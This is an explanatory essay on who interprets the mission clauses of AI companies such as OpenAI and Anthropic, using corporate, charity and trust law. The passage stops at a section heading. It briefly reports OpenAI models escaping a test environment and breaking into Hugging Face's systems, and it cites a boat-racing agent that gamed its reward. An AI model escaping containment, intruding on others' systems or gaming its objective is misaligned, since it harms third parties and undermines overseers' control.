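# Who decides what an AI organization's mission requires

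## What AI organizations' missions say and what it means to have the last word on them

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have committed themselves to a purpose beyond profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each written into their founding documents that their work should benefit humanity. Hardly anyone objects to that goal, but people disagree about what it requires, including whether to release a particular model, which customers to turn away, and when to slow down. Someone's interpretation has to prevail, and company law, charity law and bargaining power do not all favor the same person.

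A mission clause is the sentence in an organization's founding legal document that states the purpose the organization must pursue. Interpretive authority is the recognized power to say what that clause requires in a particular case, so that others must act on the answer. A chief executive who gives a speech about the mission is interpreting it, but whether anyone has to comply with that interpretation is a separate and harder question.

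### The texts and where they stand

A corporation's founding document is its certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with a state government. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established it in Delaware in December 2015 as a corporation without stock. The operative wording is in an amended version from April 2020, which Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, quoted in an open letter against the company's restructuring plans. Under that wording, the nonprofit exists "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not for "the private gain of any person". OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

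In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the Foundation controls, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's mission has since appeared in both organizations' certificates of incorporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it, on terms recorded in a California memorandum and a Delaware statement (together, the restructuring agreements). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the company's mission identical to the nonprofit's. The company cannot amend the article that states the mission without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. These requirements make changes to the wording slow and visible, but nobody has to give notice before interpreting the existing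 wording differently.

*OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published in Tech Policy Press, urged OpenAI to spell out in the new company's certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, because filing the text publicly would make those commitments visible and durable. The agreements kept the nonprofit's general wording instead.

The Charter, a page on OpenAI's website, has a weaker standing. One of its promises is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act carefully and loyally for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to help it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this second promise would legally bind the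 new company only if its certificate contained it, which it does not.

The restructuring agreements still give the Charter some legal weight. California's memorandum requires the company to publish it as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists the company's use of those principles among the commitments. A duty to publish principles is much weaker than a duty to keep each one, so an attorney general who wanted to enforce the stop-and-assist promise would have an argument but could not be sure of winning. The agreement investors signed earlier, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), was firmer. It put the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles before any obligation to make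 a profit.

OpenAI also keeps adding texts of lower rank. OpenAI's *Our principles*, which chief executive Sam Altman put out in April 2026, repeats the mission sentence and then adds a fresh list of principles, with "democratization" at the top. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June follows the same pattern. Both came after the restructuring agreements, which refer only to the Charter. (The wording of the mission has moved about elsewhere too: Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped all mention of safety from its mission statement.)

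Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives the same purpose. Anthropic has changed the clause at least once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate had "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of "the long-term benefit of humanity".

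Google DeepMind's sentence, "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", looks much like the other two. It appears on its website, for example in *Finding humour in AI*. But Google DeepMind describes itself as a team, formed from two of Google's laboratories, and Lévesque classes Google and its parent Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. A dissenting researcher can quote the sentence in a meeting, but it does not bind Alphabet's directors to a public purpose, so it is a mission statement and not a mission clause.

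OpenAI's mission names an outcome without specifying who must bring it about, so its Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's missions name an activity, building AI, and then qualify it. This makes it easier to argue at OpenAI than at the other two that the mission calls for *not* building something.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, a board of directors oversees the business and chooses the chief executive. Stockholders, who own shares of the company, usually vote on who sits on the board. Anthropic notes, in an explanation of its own governance, that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. So whatever interests the law allows directors to consider, the only people who can remove or sue them care mostly about returns.

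A nonprofit corporation has a board but no owners, which removes the pressure for profit but also the people who would normally complain. Delaware's highest court held in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case on which Not For Private Gain relies, that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces that duty on behalf of the people the charity exists to serve. For OpenAI, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, those people are "all of humanity".

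OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its mission clause. Stockholders keep the rights to vote and to sue, and Anthropic concedes that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The attorneys general obtained an exception for OpenAI Group. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

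In a trust, a trustee holds property and must use it for someone else's benefit. A purpose trust exists to carry out a purpose rather than to benefit named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that holds a special class of Anthropic stock. The trustees can use this stock to elect a majority of the company's directors, but they do not run the company.

### Five powers that people run together

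"Who controls the mission?" combines at least five questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all of them.

- Saying what the mission requires. This is interpretive authority proper: a decision that the clause calls for a certain act, which others must then follow.

- Appointing and removing the people who say it. The LTBT can replace a director whose reading it dislikes, but it cannot put its own reading in place of the board's. At OpenAI Group only the Foundation can appoint directors. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

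- Having standing, which is the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Everyone alive is a beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, and as a rule the attorney general has to do the suing for them.

- Imposing a consequence, such as blocking a release, undoing a transaction or making somebody pay.

- Having effective power, the ability to get one's reading of the mission acted on, whether or not any rule grants it.

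OpenAI's best-known crisis shows how much the last of these can differ from the rest. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive. He returned after a wave of support, including from employees, who had no vote on the matter. According to the company's lawyers in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), virtually all of its employees supported him.

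Six groups have some claim to the interpretive power itself, in no particular order:

- Boards of directors, who oversee the organization and owe duties that refer to its purpose.

- Special committees and trusts, to which a contract or a founding document gives a role in protecting the mission.

- Executives, who publish readings of the mission all the time. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, for instance, sets the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which is one possible reading of the clause and a good deal more specific than the clause itself.

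- Staff, who build and test the systems and can refuse to.

- Attorneys general, who speak for a charity's beneficiaries.

- Courts, which read certificates of incorporation much as they read contracts. Not For Private Gain explains that Delaware's judges follow the plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous.

### One case, five hands

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that would sell very well. Management has tested it, found that it falls below the company's own risk thresholds, and says it is safe to release. Several of the company's researchers think the tests missed something and ask the board to hold the model back. Everyone accepts the mission clause, but management takes it as a reason to release, since a useful model benefits people now, while the researchers take it as a reason to wait.

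At OpenAI, five different parties could hold the five powers. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, could say that the mission requires a delay. The California Attorney General secured a term that lets the SSC halt a release even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. The full Foundation board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them if they resist. If the company shipped the model anyway, the researchers would probably lack standing to sue, but California's attorney general could bring a complaint under the memorandum. The San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under that document, would decide whether to order anything. Executives and engineers would have a great deal of influence over what the committee learned about the model, and when.

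Anthropic's researchers would be asking the board to decide, and its directors, who are not covered by OpenAI's special rule for safety, would have to balance the mission against returns. The LTBT's trustees could replace directors they had elected, but Anthropic expects them to work on long-range matters, not intervene in day-to-day decisions. One such matter is whether the company's leaders have reason to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risk. If the board chose wrongly, the right to sue would belong to stockholders, some of whom would have profited from the release. At Google DeepMind, the researchers could use the mission only to persuade, and an ordinary corporate hierarchy would make the decision.

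The five parties that share authority over OpenAI's mission may not be very separate in practice, because most of the people who might have to overrule the company also direct it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also took a seat on OpenAI Group's board after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that this was still the case.

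Some evidence suggests that the committee has real power. In OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had held up others. Kolter also reported no pushback. This testimony counts slightly against Lévesque's view that the leading AI companies all eventually resolve such tensions in favor of financial interest. It is weak evidence because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost.

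An episode from the summer of 2026 suggests the opposite. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of this at the time. If it did not, the responders had the last word on a safety question, although no one had given them that authority.

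The running case also raises the prior question of whether the researchers' worry is a "safety and security" issue. Suppose they fear that the model will put large numbers of people out of work, not that it might help someone build a weapon. If that is a safety and security issue, OpenAI Group's directors may look only at the mission, and the SSC has its approval right. If it is not, the directors go back to balancing the mission against returns, and the SSC may have no say. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase, as Not For Private Gain complains, and whoever interprets it will have settled much of the dispute before anyone reads the mission clause.

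## Why "benefit humanity" does not settle hard cases

In the running case, management and the researchers accept the same mission clause but draw opposite conclusions from it. This can happen for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

### Vague, ambiguous, general or just disputed

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that more information would not settle. Someone can know a man's height to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall. "Benefit" is also vague. If a model makes most people slightly richer but puts some permanently out of work, even a complete account of its effects may not settle whether it benefits humanity.

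The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is ambiguous. It could describe AGI that leaves every person better off, or AGI whose gains outweigh its losses across humanity as a whole. A model that puts one translator out of work does not meet the first standard but could easily meet the second. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote of ensuring that its breakthroughs "benefit the most people possible", which is a third standard because it depends on how many people benefit, regardless of how much each one gains. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by picking one meaning and writing it down, but the new wording will usually still be vague.

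"Benefit" is a general word that clearly covers both cancer drugs and cheaper tax advice, but a mission to "benefit humanity" doesn't determine which one a company should pursue if it has enough computing power for only one. Directors who mean exactly the same thing by "benefit" can also disagree about facts, such as whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that even careful drafting cannot make a rule settle every case. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned cars for the sake of quiet never weighed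 that quiet against a child's fun, so an official has to make that choice when a child brings a toy car to the park.

Undecided aims matter most for mission clauses. OpenAI's founders probably had no view in 2015 about a profitable model that passes its tests but worries some of the company's researchers, so the question of what they intended may have no answer.

Open texture also affects words that once looked exact. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the "release" of a model, and for years it was fairly clear when a company had released one. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI's main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, covers models the company uses only internally, while a newer rulebook from May 2026 mostly does not.

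### Rules and standards

"Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the difference is whether someone works out what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, case by case, as with a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what is allowed and judges have to decide each case. Rules are worth the extra work for situations that come up often in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

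On Kaplow's reasoning, a standard is a sensible choice for a mission clause because an AI company makes a limited number of major releases and each model differs from the last. For recurring decisions, OpenAI has something closer to rules, chiefly the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, but these can become outdated. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to. By then OpenAI had classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities. The framework listed no safeguards for that level, and OpenAI was improvising them.

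A standard is easy to write only because someone decides later what it requires in particular cases. Courts sometimes do this for vague charitable purposes. But if nobody with authority rules on what "benefit humanity" required in a past case, directors ten years later will have no more guidance than the first directors had.

### The running case in numbers

Suppose releasing the model now would bring 100 units of benefit, in any unit that measures both gains and losses. Release also adds a small chance of a catastrophe. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the size of the catastrophe, and a director who goes by expected value releases the model if the expected loss is below 100.

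| Whose losses count | Size of loss | Added chance | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | Release |
| Living and future people | 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 | Hold |
| Living people | 50,000 | 0.3% | 150 | Hold |

Two researchers could both vote to hold back the model for different reasons. One accepts management's estimate of the risk but disagrees about values, because this researcher also counts people who are not yet born. The other counts only the living, as management does, but disagrees about the facts and thinks the risk is three times as high.

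More testing might persuade the researcher who doubts the estimate. The highest chance of loss a director can accept is 100 divided by the size of the loss, which is 0.2% for someone who counts only living people. Good evidence that the true figure is 0.1% would therefore settle the matter. For someone who counts future people fully, the highest acceptable chance is 0.02%. Even if management ran tests that halved the estimated risk to 0.05%, the expected loss would be 250, which is still more than 100.

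Anthropic's mission clause, with its "long-term benefit of humanity", suggests that future people count, while OpenAI's "all of humanity" could include them or not. But "long-term" does not specify how much they count. At a 0.1% risk, a director would decide against release if they gave future people's losses more than one-ninth the weight of losses to the living (50 + 450 × 1/9 = 100), and no company's certificate specifies such a weight. The example also leaves out anything future people would gain from an earlier release. Someone who thinks those gains are large would put the benefit well above 100, and if they put it above 500, they would release the model even while counting future people in full.

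In practice the factual question may be nearly as hard to settle. Nobody can release a model a thousand times to measure how often catastrophe follows, so estimates of 0.1% and 0.3% may both be defensible on the day of the vote. The directors then have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which is again a question of values. Altman's April 2026 statement of OpenAI's principles could support either side. The researchers could quote the principle of erring toward caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, while management could quote the aim of putting truly general AI into as many hands as possible.

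### Whoever controls the gaps completes the text

A mission clause resembles a contract that leaves most situations out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why economists think nearly all contracts are incomplete. Drafters cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a third party fill it once they know more.

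The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore treated ownership of an asset, such as a factory, as residual control, meaning the right to make every decision about it that no contract has assigned to someone else. They concluded that joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions not covered by the contract affect profit most. That conclusion is about profit, so it does not establish who *should* control a mission. But the idea of residual control still applies, because whoever decides what a mission's text leaves open in effect completes it.

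The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) handles two vague requirements by naming who interprets them. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably requires. If the two organizations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation board's view prevails, so the Foundation can insist on more staff. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, and OpenAI Group's own board decides who qualifies. A director who runs one of OpenAI's large customers therefore counts as independent if the board thinks so. The memorandum does not name anyone to decide what the disputed phrase "safety and security" means.

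A body with the right to fill a gap may not use it. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority from real authority, which is roughly effective power. In the model, a subordinate who expects a well-informed superior to step in has less reason to find things out, so a superior can sometimes learn more by credibly staying uninformed. In the running case, second-guessing every test may make the testing less thorough, but if the board never looks at the tests, management makes the decision.

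The analogy between missions and contracts also has a limit. The parties to a contract can renegotiate when a gap appears, but humanity does not take part when OpenAI's directors discuss what would benefit it.

### The comparison with misspecified AI objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly interested in AI systems themselves. Reinforcement learning trains a system to pursue a reward function, a formula that scores its actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles hitting targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are as routine as gaps in contracts, and largely unavoidable for similar reasons. Designers, like contract drafters, cannot foresee every situation. Engineering and drafting both take time and money. And nobody knows how to encode some goals, just as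 nobody could prove in court whether some contract terms had been met.

The boat's reward was points in a game, a precise measure that turned out to be the wrong target. "Benefit humanity" has the opposite problem because it is roughly the right target but imprecise. A company that replaced this mission with a number, such as users or revenue, would have a more precise target but be more likely to pursue the wrong one, as the boat did.

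Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison between contracts and AI objectives is imperfect. A human agent has personal goals and needs an incentive to serve someone else's, whereas a designer chooses the AI system's goal. They think this difference is smaller than it looks, because a system with a misstated reward has a different goal from its designer's anyway. Explanations of incomplete contracts that depend on bargaining also apply less clearly to AI, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward.

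The bigger difference is that people have help filling gaps in a contract. Suppose a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that a court and her employer would hold her responsible for breaking it, and that she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Today's language models know far more about human norms than that robot does, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face.

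Directors are human, so on ordinary matters they can rely on shared norms, as the worker does. They know without a written rule that they may not lie to the board's safety committee. But shared norms don't settle the cases that divide people. No court or custom has established how much risk to future generations a company may take for the sake of people alive now, so on that question directors have about as little outside guidance as the robot has about the vase.

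### Does a vague mission constrain anyone?

A skeptic can go further and argue that a clause like this has no effect at all:

1. Almost any profitable decision helps somebody, so a company can always give a sincere account on which the decision benefits humanity.

2. The company's own directors choose which account to adopt.

3. Those directors need investors' money, which pushes them toward the profitable account.

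4. Nobody can prove them wrong, because proof would need a measure of benefit that the clause does not supply.

So the directors do what they would have done without the clause.

The skeptic is right about much of this. Claims Journal (2026) notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides how to weigh the interests involved and what to report about the benefits and harms. Lévesque points to the rising cost of training and running AI systems as a reason companies need money. The skeptic's best evidence is Lévesque's finding that the companies all favor financial interest in the end, but this finding cannot show what they would have done without a mission.

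The claim that almost any decision fits the clause is too strong. OpenAI's directors could not share out the nonprofit's assets among themselves, or sell their best system to one government for use in subduing the rest. The words also exclude some reasons, which probably matters more often. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, once explained that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If so, "a rival will get there first" is not enough to justify a release. Management in the running case would have to add why that would be worse for humanity and not only for OpenAI. (It might well have an answer.)

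OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement is weak evidence for the same point. Its tax filing for 2022, as quoted by The Fletcher School, described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI has also removed the phrase about financial return. The researchers in the running case could have cited both. A company would have little reason to drop such words if it thought they made no difference, although OpenAI may simply have been matching the form to its certificate.

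Outsiders can also criticize a company's decisions without a measure of benefit. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission, and to make senior staff available to the attorney general's office every quarter. When a company has to give reasons, outsiders can notice if they contradict the reasons it gave earlier. This works only if the reports discuss difficult decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee delayed models, and a report without this information would be of little use for finding such contradictions.

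Vagueness also has some value. In his principles, Altman writes that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry was misplaced in retrospect. If a founding document had turned that worry into a rule, the rule would have outlasted the reason for it. Precise goals can also distort effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some of the tasks can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving. An AI company that measured its mission by the number of people it served could similarly put less effort into safety.

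The skeptic's remaining points, about who decides what "benefit humanity" means and who needs the money, are serious. But they concern who interprets the clause more than how it is worded. The same vague words will constrain a company more if the person interpreting them does not depend on its investors.

### "Stop and assist"

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a value-aligned rival that nears AGI first, instead of competing with it. That promise looks much more like a rule than "benefit humanity" does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

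The number does not settle when OpenAI must stop competing, because somebody still has to estimate the chance and judge whether the rival is value-aligned. The Charter assigns neither task to an outsider, so both fall to OpenAI, the company that would have to stop. OpenAI also left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. In addition, the rival has to get close to AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A chief executive who believes that will not readily conclude that someone else is ahead.

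Microsoft may have gained the power to block part of the promise early on. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. According to New Yorker reporting quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei put preserving this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud. The account warrants some caution because Tech Brew traces part of it to Amodei's own notes, and he now runs Anthropic, a competitor. Even with the veto, OpenAI would have been free to assist a rival in other ways, such as by sharing research.

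The promise is still formally in place. Not For Private Gain's comparison of OpenAI before and after the 2025 restructuring lists it as surviving with the rest of the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. OpenAI has said little publicly about how it now regards the promise, but its newer statements are less favorable to it. Altman's April principles contain no promise to stop competing. He expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserves the right to change position but promises to be open about it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, whereas the Charter gives the danger of a competitive race as the reason for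 the promise.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to define AGI because, for years, their agreement provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to specify when that would be. The Charter's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" but leaves open which work counts and how to value it. According to a 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

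Like the boat's points, this definition is precise but can miss what matters. A very profitable advertising system might qualify as AGI, while a free system that outperformed every scientist might not.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. Contract theorists describe this kind of arrangement, in which the parties leave a term vague and agree on a third party to apply it. The panel could have rejected a premature declaration, but nothing in the published terms let it act if OpenAI didn't make one.

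The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on April 27 they replaced both with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and receive a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) concluded that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, and The Decoder and Willison both report that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the panel, which has nothing to verify without that clause.

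Dates worked for Microsoft because it cared about how long it would have access and be paid. A date cannot substitute for a benefit to humanity, so OpenAI's mission clause still refers to AGI, and no outside body determines when it has arrived. Less now depends on when AGI arrives, because Not For Private Gain's comparison lists the nonprofit's governance of AGI, once developed, among the protections lost in the restructuring.

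In the running case, independent experts on a panel of that kind could still examine the tests and say whether 0.1% or 0.3% is the better estimate, but they would have no special claim to decide whether future people count.

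## How trust law treats vague purposes

Judges had to interpret purposes as broad as "benefit humanity" long before AI companies existed, because people left money for such purposes in their wills. The rules judges made cover when a vague purpose is valid, who decides what it requires, and when a court will overrule that decision. Only some of these rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of charity law developed from them.

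### Why a trust for "benevolence and liberality" failed

In 1801 an Englishwoman named Ann Cracherode made a will that left the remainder of her estate, about £30,000, to the Bishop of Durham to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. After her death, her relatives sued. According to the law report of *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* in the High Court of Chancery, their lawyers argued that nobody could tell what "liberality" covered. They said that combats between gladiators and wild beasts had once counted, and that a public exhibition of pictures might count now.

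Sir William Grant ruled for the relatives in 1804, and Lord Eldon upheld the ruling in 1805. Both reasoned that a court must be able to supervise a trust. The court would have to stop the bishop if he misused the money and carry out the trust itself if he died, and it could do neither without knowing which uses the will allowed. As Grant put it, "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust". The bishop had never claimed to own the money, so it went to the relatives.

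Grant also required somebody "in whose favour the Court can decree performance", meaning a person entitled to demand that the trustee carry out the trust. After *Morice*, a private trust needed a purpose certain enough for a court to apply and somebody able to enforce the trust. Skeptics about mission clauses worry that nobody can prove the directors wrong. Grant and Eldon had the same worry about the bishop and thought it serious enough to void the trust.

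### Why charities escape the rule

Grant made an exception for charity. A gift for a charitable purpose would not fail, however general its wording, because the court or the Crown would work out the details. The bishop's lawyers cited an older case about a gift to the poor in general. No court could have divided the money among all the poor in the kingdom, so the judges used it to maintain 40 poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a school. The attorney general enforces charitable trusts in place of a beneficiary.

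The exception made it important to know which purposes were charitable. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed this in 1891 in *Income Tax Special Commissioners v Pemsel*, a dispute over tax relief. Lord Macnaghten sorted charitable purposes into four categories. LexisNexis' *Pemsel's case meaning* lists them as the relief of poverty, the advancement of education, the advancement of religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community.

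The fourth head of charity sounds as broad as "benefit humanity", but judges have generally admitted only purposes that resemble ones already accepted as charitable. So in *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson*, the House of Lords struck down a gift to "charitable or benevolent" objects, because the word "or" would have let the executors spend everything on causes that were benevolent but not charitable. By contrast, the judge who first heard *Whicker v Hume* upheld a gift for education "in every part of the world", although the relatives called it too vague. A gift could cover the whole world if its purpose fell within the recognized categories.

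Lord Eldon also discussed a will that left money for books to promote virtue, religion and the happiness of mankind. An earlier judge had found that purpose too indefinite. Eldon would have been inclined to uphold the gift by taking "the happiness of mankind" to mean the happiness that religious and virtuous learning brings. A judge could read OpenAI's clause similarly, by tying "benefits all of humanity" closely to artificial general intelligence instead of treating it as permission to do anything good.

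### What counts as abuse of a trustee's discretion

Once a trust is valid, its trustees make the first decision about what to do with the property. In *Lehtimäki v Cooper*, a 2020 case about an English charity, Lady Arden explained how courts review such decisions. Her judgment, published by The National Archives, leaves it to the decision-maker to reach a view in good faith. A court will not intervene merely because that view turns out to be wrong, but it will if the person acted improperly or unreasonably. American courts apply a similar test, which they call abuse of discretion. Suppose trustees had to make the decision in the running case. A court could find abuse if they

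- voted for release because one of them stood to profit from it;
- used a power that the trust had not given them;
- refused to look at the researchers' evidence, and so never really exercised their judgment; or
- reached a decision that no reasonable trustee could have reached.

If the trustees read the evidence, considered the trust's purpose and honestly decided to release a model, a court would uphold their decision even if the judge would have waited. It would also uphold a decision to hold the model back if they reached it the same way.

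Judges hold back partly because the founder chose the trustees, not the court, to make these decisions. *Trusts* (2021), a practitioner's article on the case, adds that without this restraint every question might have a right and a wrong answer, and trustees acting in good faith would constantly risk a court's intervention. Lady Arden also thought that strict review would discourage people from serving. This restraint is awkward for missions like OpenAI's, because a vague purpose allows more reasonable readings than a precise one and so leaves a court less to correct.

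Courts give trustees this latitude over choices the trust document leaves to them, but usually decide for themselves what the document means. In the running case, deciding whether a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is worth taking looks like a choice for the trustees. A judge would be readier to decide whether mass unemployment counts as a "safety and security" issue, because that looks more like a question about what the words mean.

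### When trustees hand the decision to a court

Trustees who cannot settle a question can surrender it to a court, as the trustees of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation did in *Lehtimäki*. When the foundation's founders, the philanthropists Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper, divorced, they agreed that Cooper would leave with a $360 million grant for her new charity. The trustees asked a court to decide whether to approve the grant. It also needed a vote of the foundation's members, and Dr Lehtimäki, the only member without a conflict of interest, worried about giving so much to a charity with a very limited track record.

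In *Lehtimäki and others (Respondents) v Cooper (Appellant)* (2020), a judge approved a charity's grant while accepting that a reasonable person in the trustees' position could disagree. According to the press summary, the UK Supreme Court then ordered Lehtimäki to vote for the grant. The majority held that once a court has decided what is in a charity's best interests, the question is settled and everyone with a duty to the charity must help carry out the decision. Mills (2020), in *Where duty lies*, notes that the question can reopen if there is an appeal, if circumstances change significantly before anyone acts, or if something went badly wrong in court. Lady Arden agreed with the order but rejected the majority's reasoning. She treated the case as a rare exception, justified because the founders' quarrel threatened the charity's existence.

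So a court can make the final decision even on a matter of judgment, but usually only if the trustees ask it to. Going to court is also slow. More than three years passed between Lehtimäki's witness statement and the final ruling, and in that time a company would probably have replaced the model in the running case several times.

### Cy pres, step by step

Sometimes a purpose stops making sense. Cy pres, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible", is the doctrine by which a court redirects charitable assets to a similar purpose when the original one can no longer sensibly be carried out. *Charitable Gift Economy* (2015), an article in the Boston University Law Review, describes the usual procedure:

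1. The trustees conclude that the purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable. Newer versions of the rule add "wasteful".
2. They petition a court and notify the attorney general, who may take part.
3. The court checks that a valid charitable trust exists and that the obstacle is real.
4. The court asks whether the donor had a general wish to support charity or cared only about this one purpose. In the second case, the property may go to the donor's heirs.
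5. If the donor had a general charitable intent, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one.

One court changed the terms of a fund for travelers who stopped in Saint Louis on their way to settle the West, because there were no longer any such travelers.

The outcome of the fourth step often depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 artworks to Fisk University in Tennessee on condition that it display them together and never sell them. When Fisk ran short of money, a trial judge found that O'Keeffe had wanted only this specific arrangement. An appeals court found a more general aim, to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South, though neither court had any new statement from O'Keeffe. Fisk eventually won approval for a plan to sell a half share in the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million.

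### The Buck Trust

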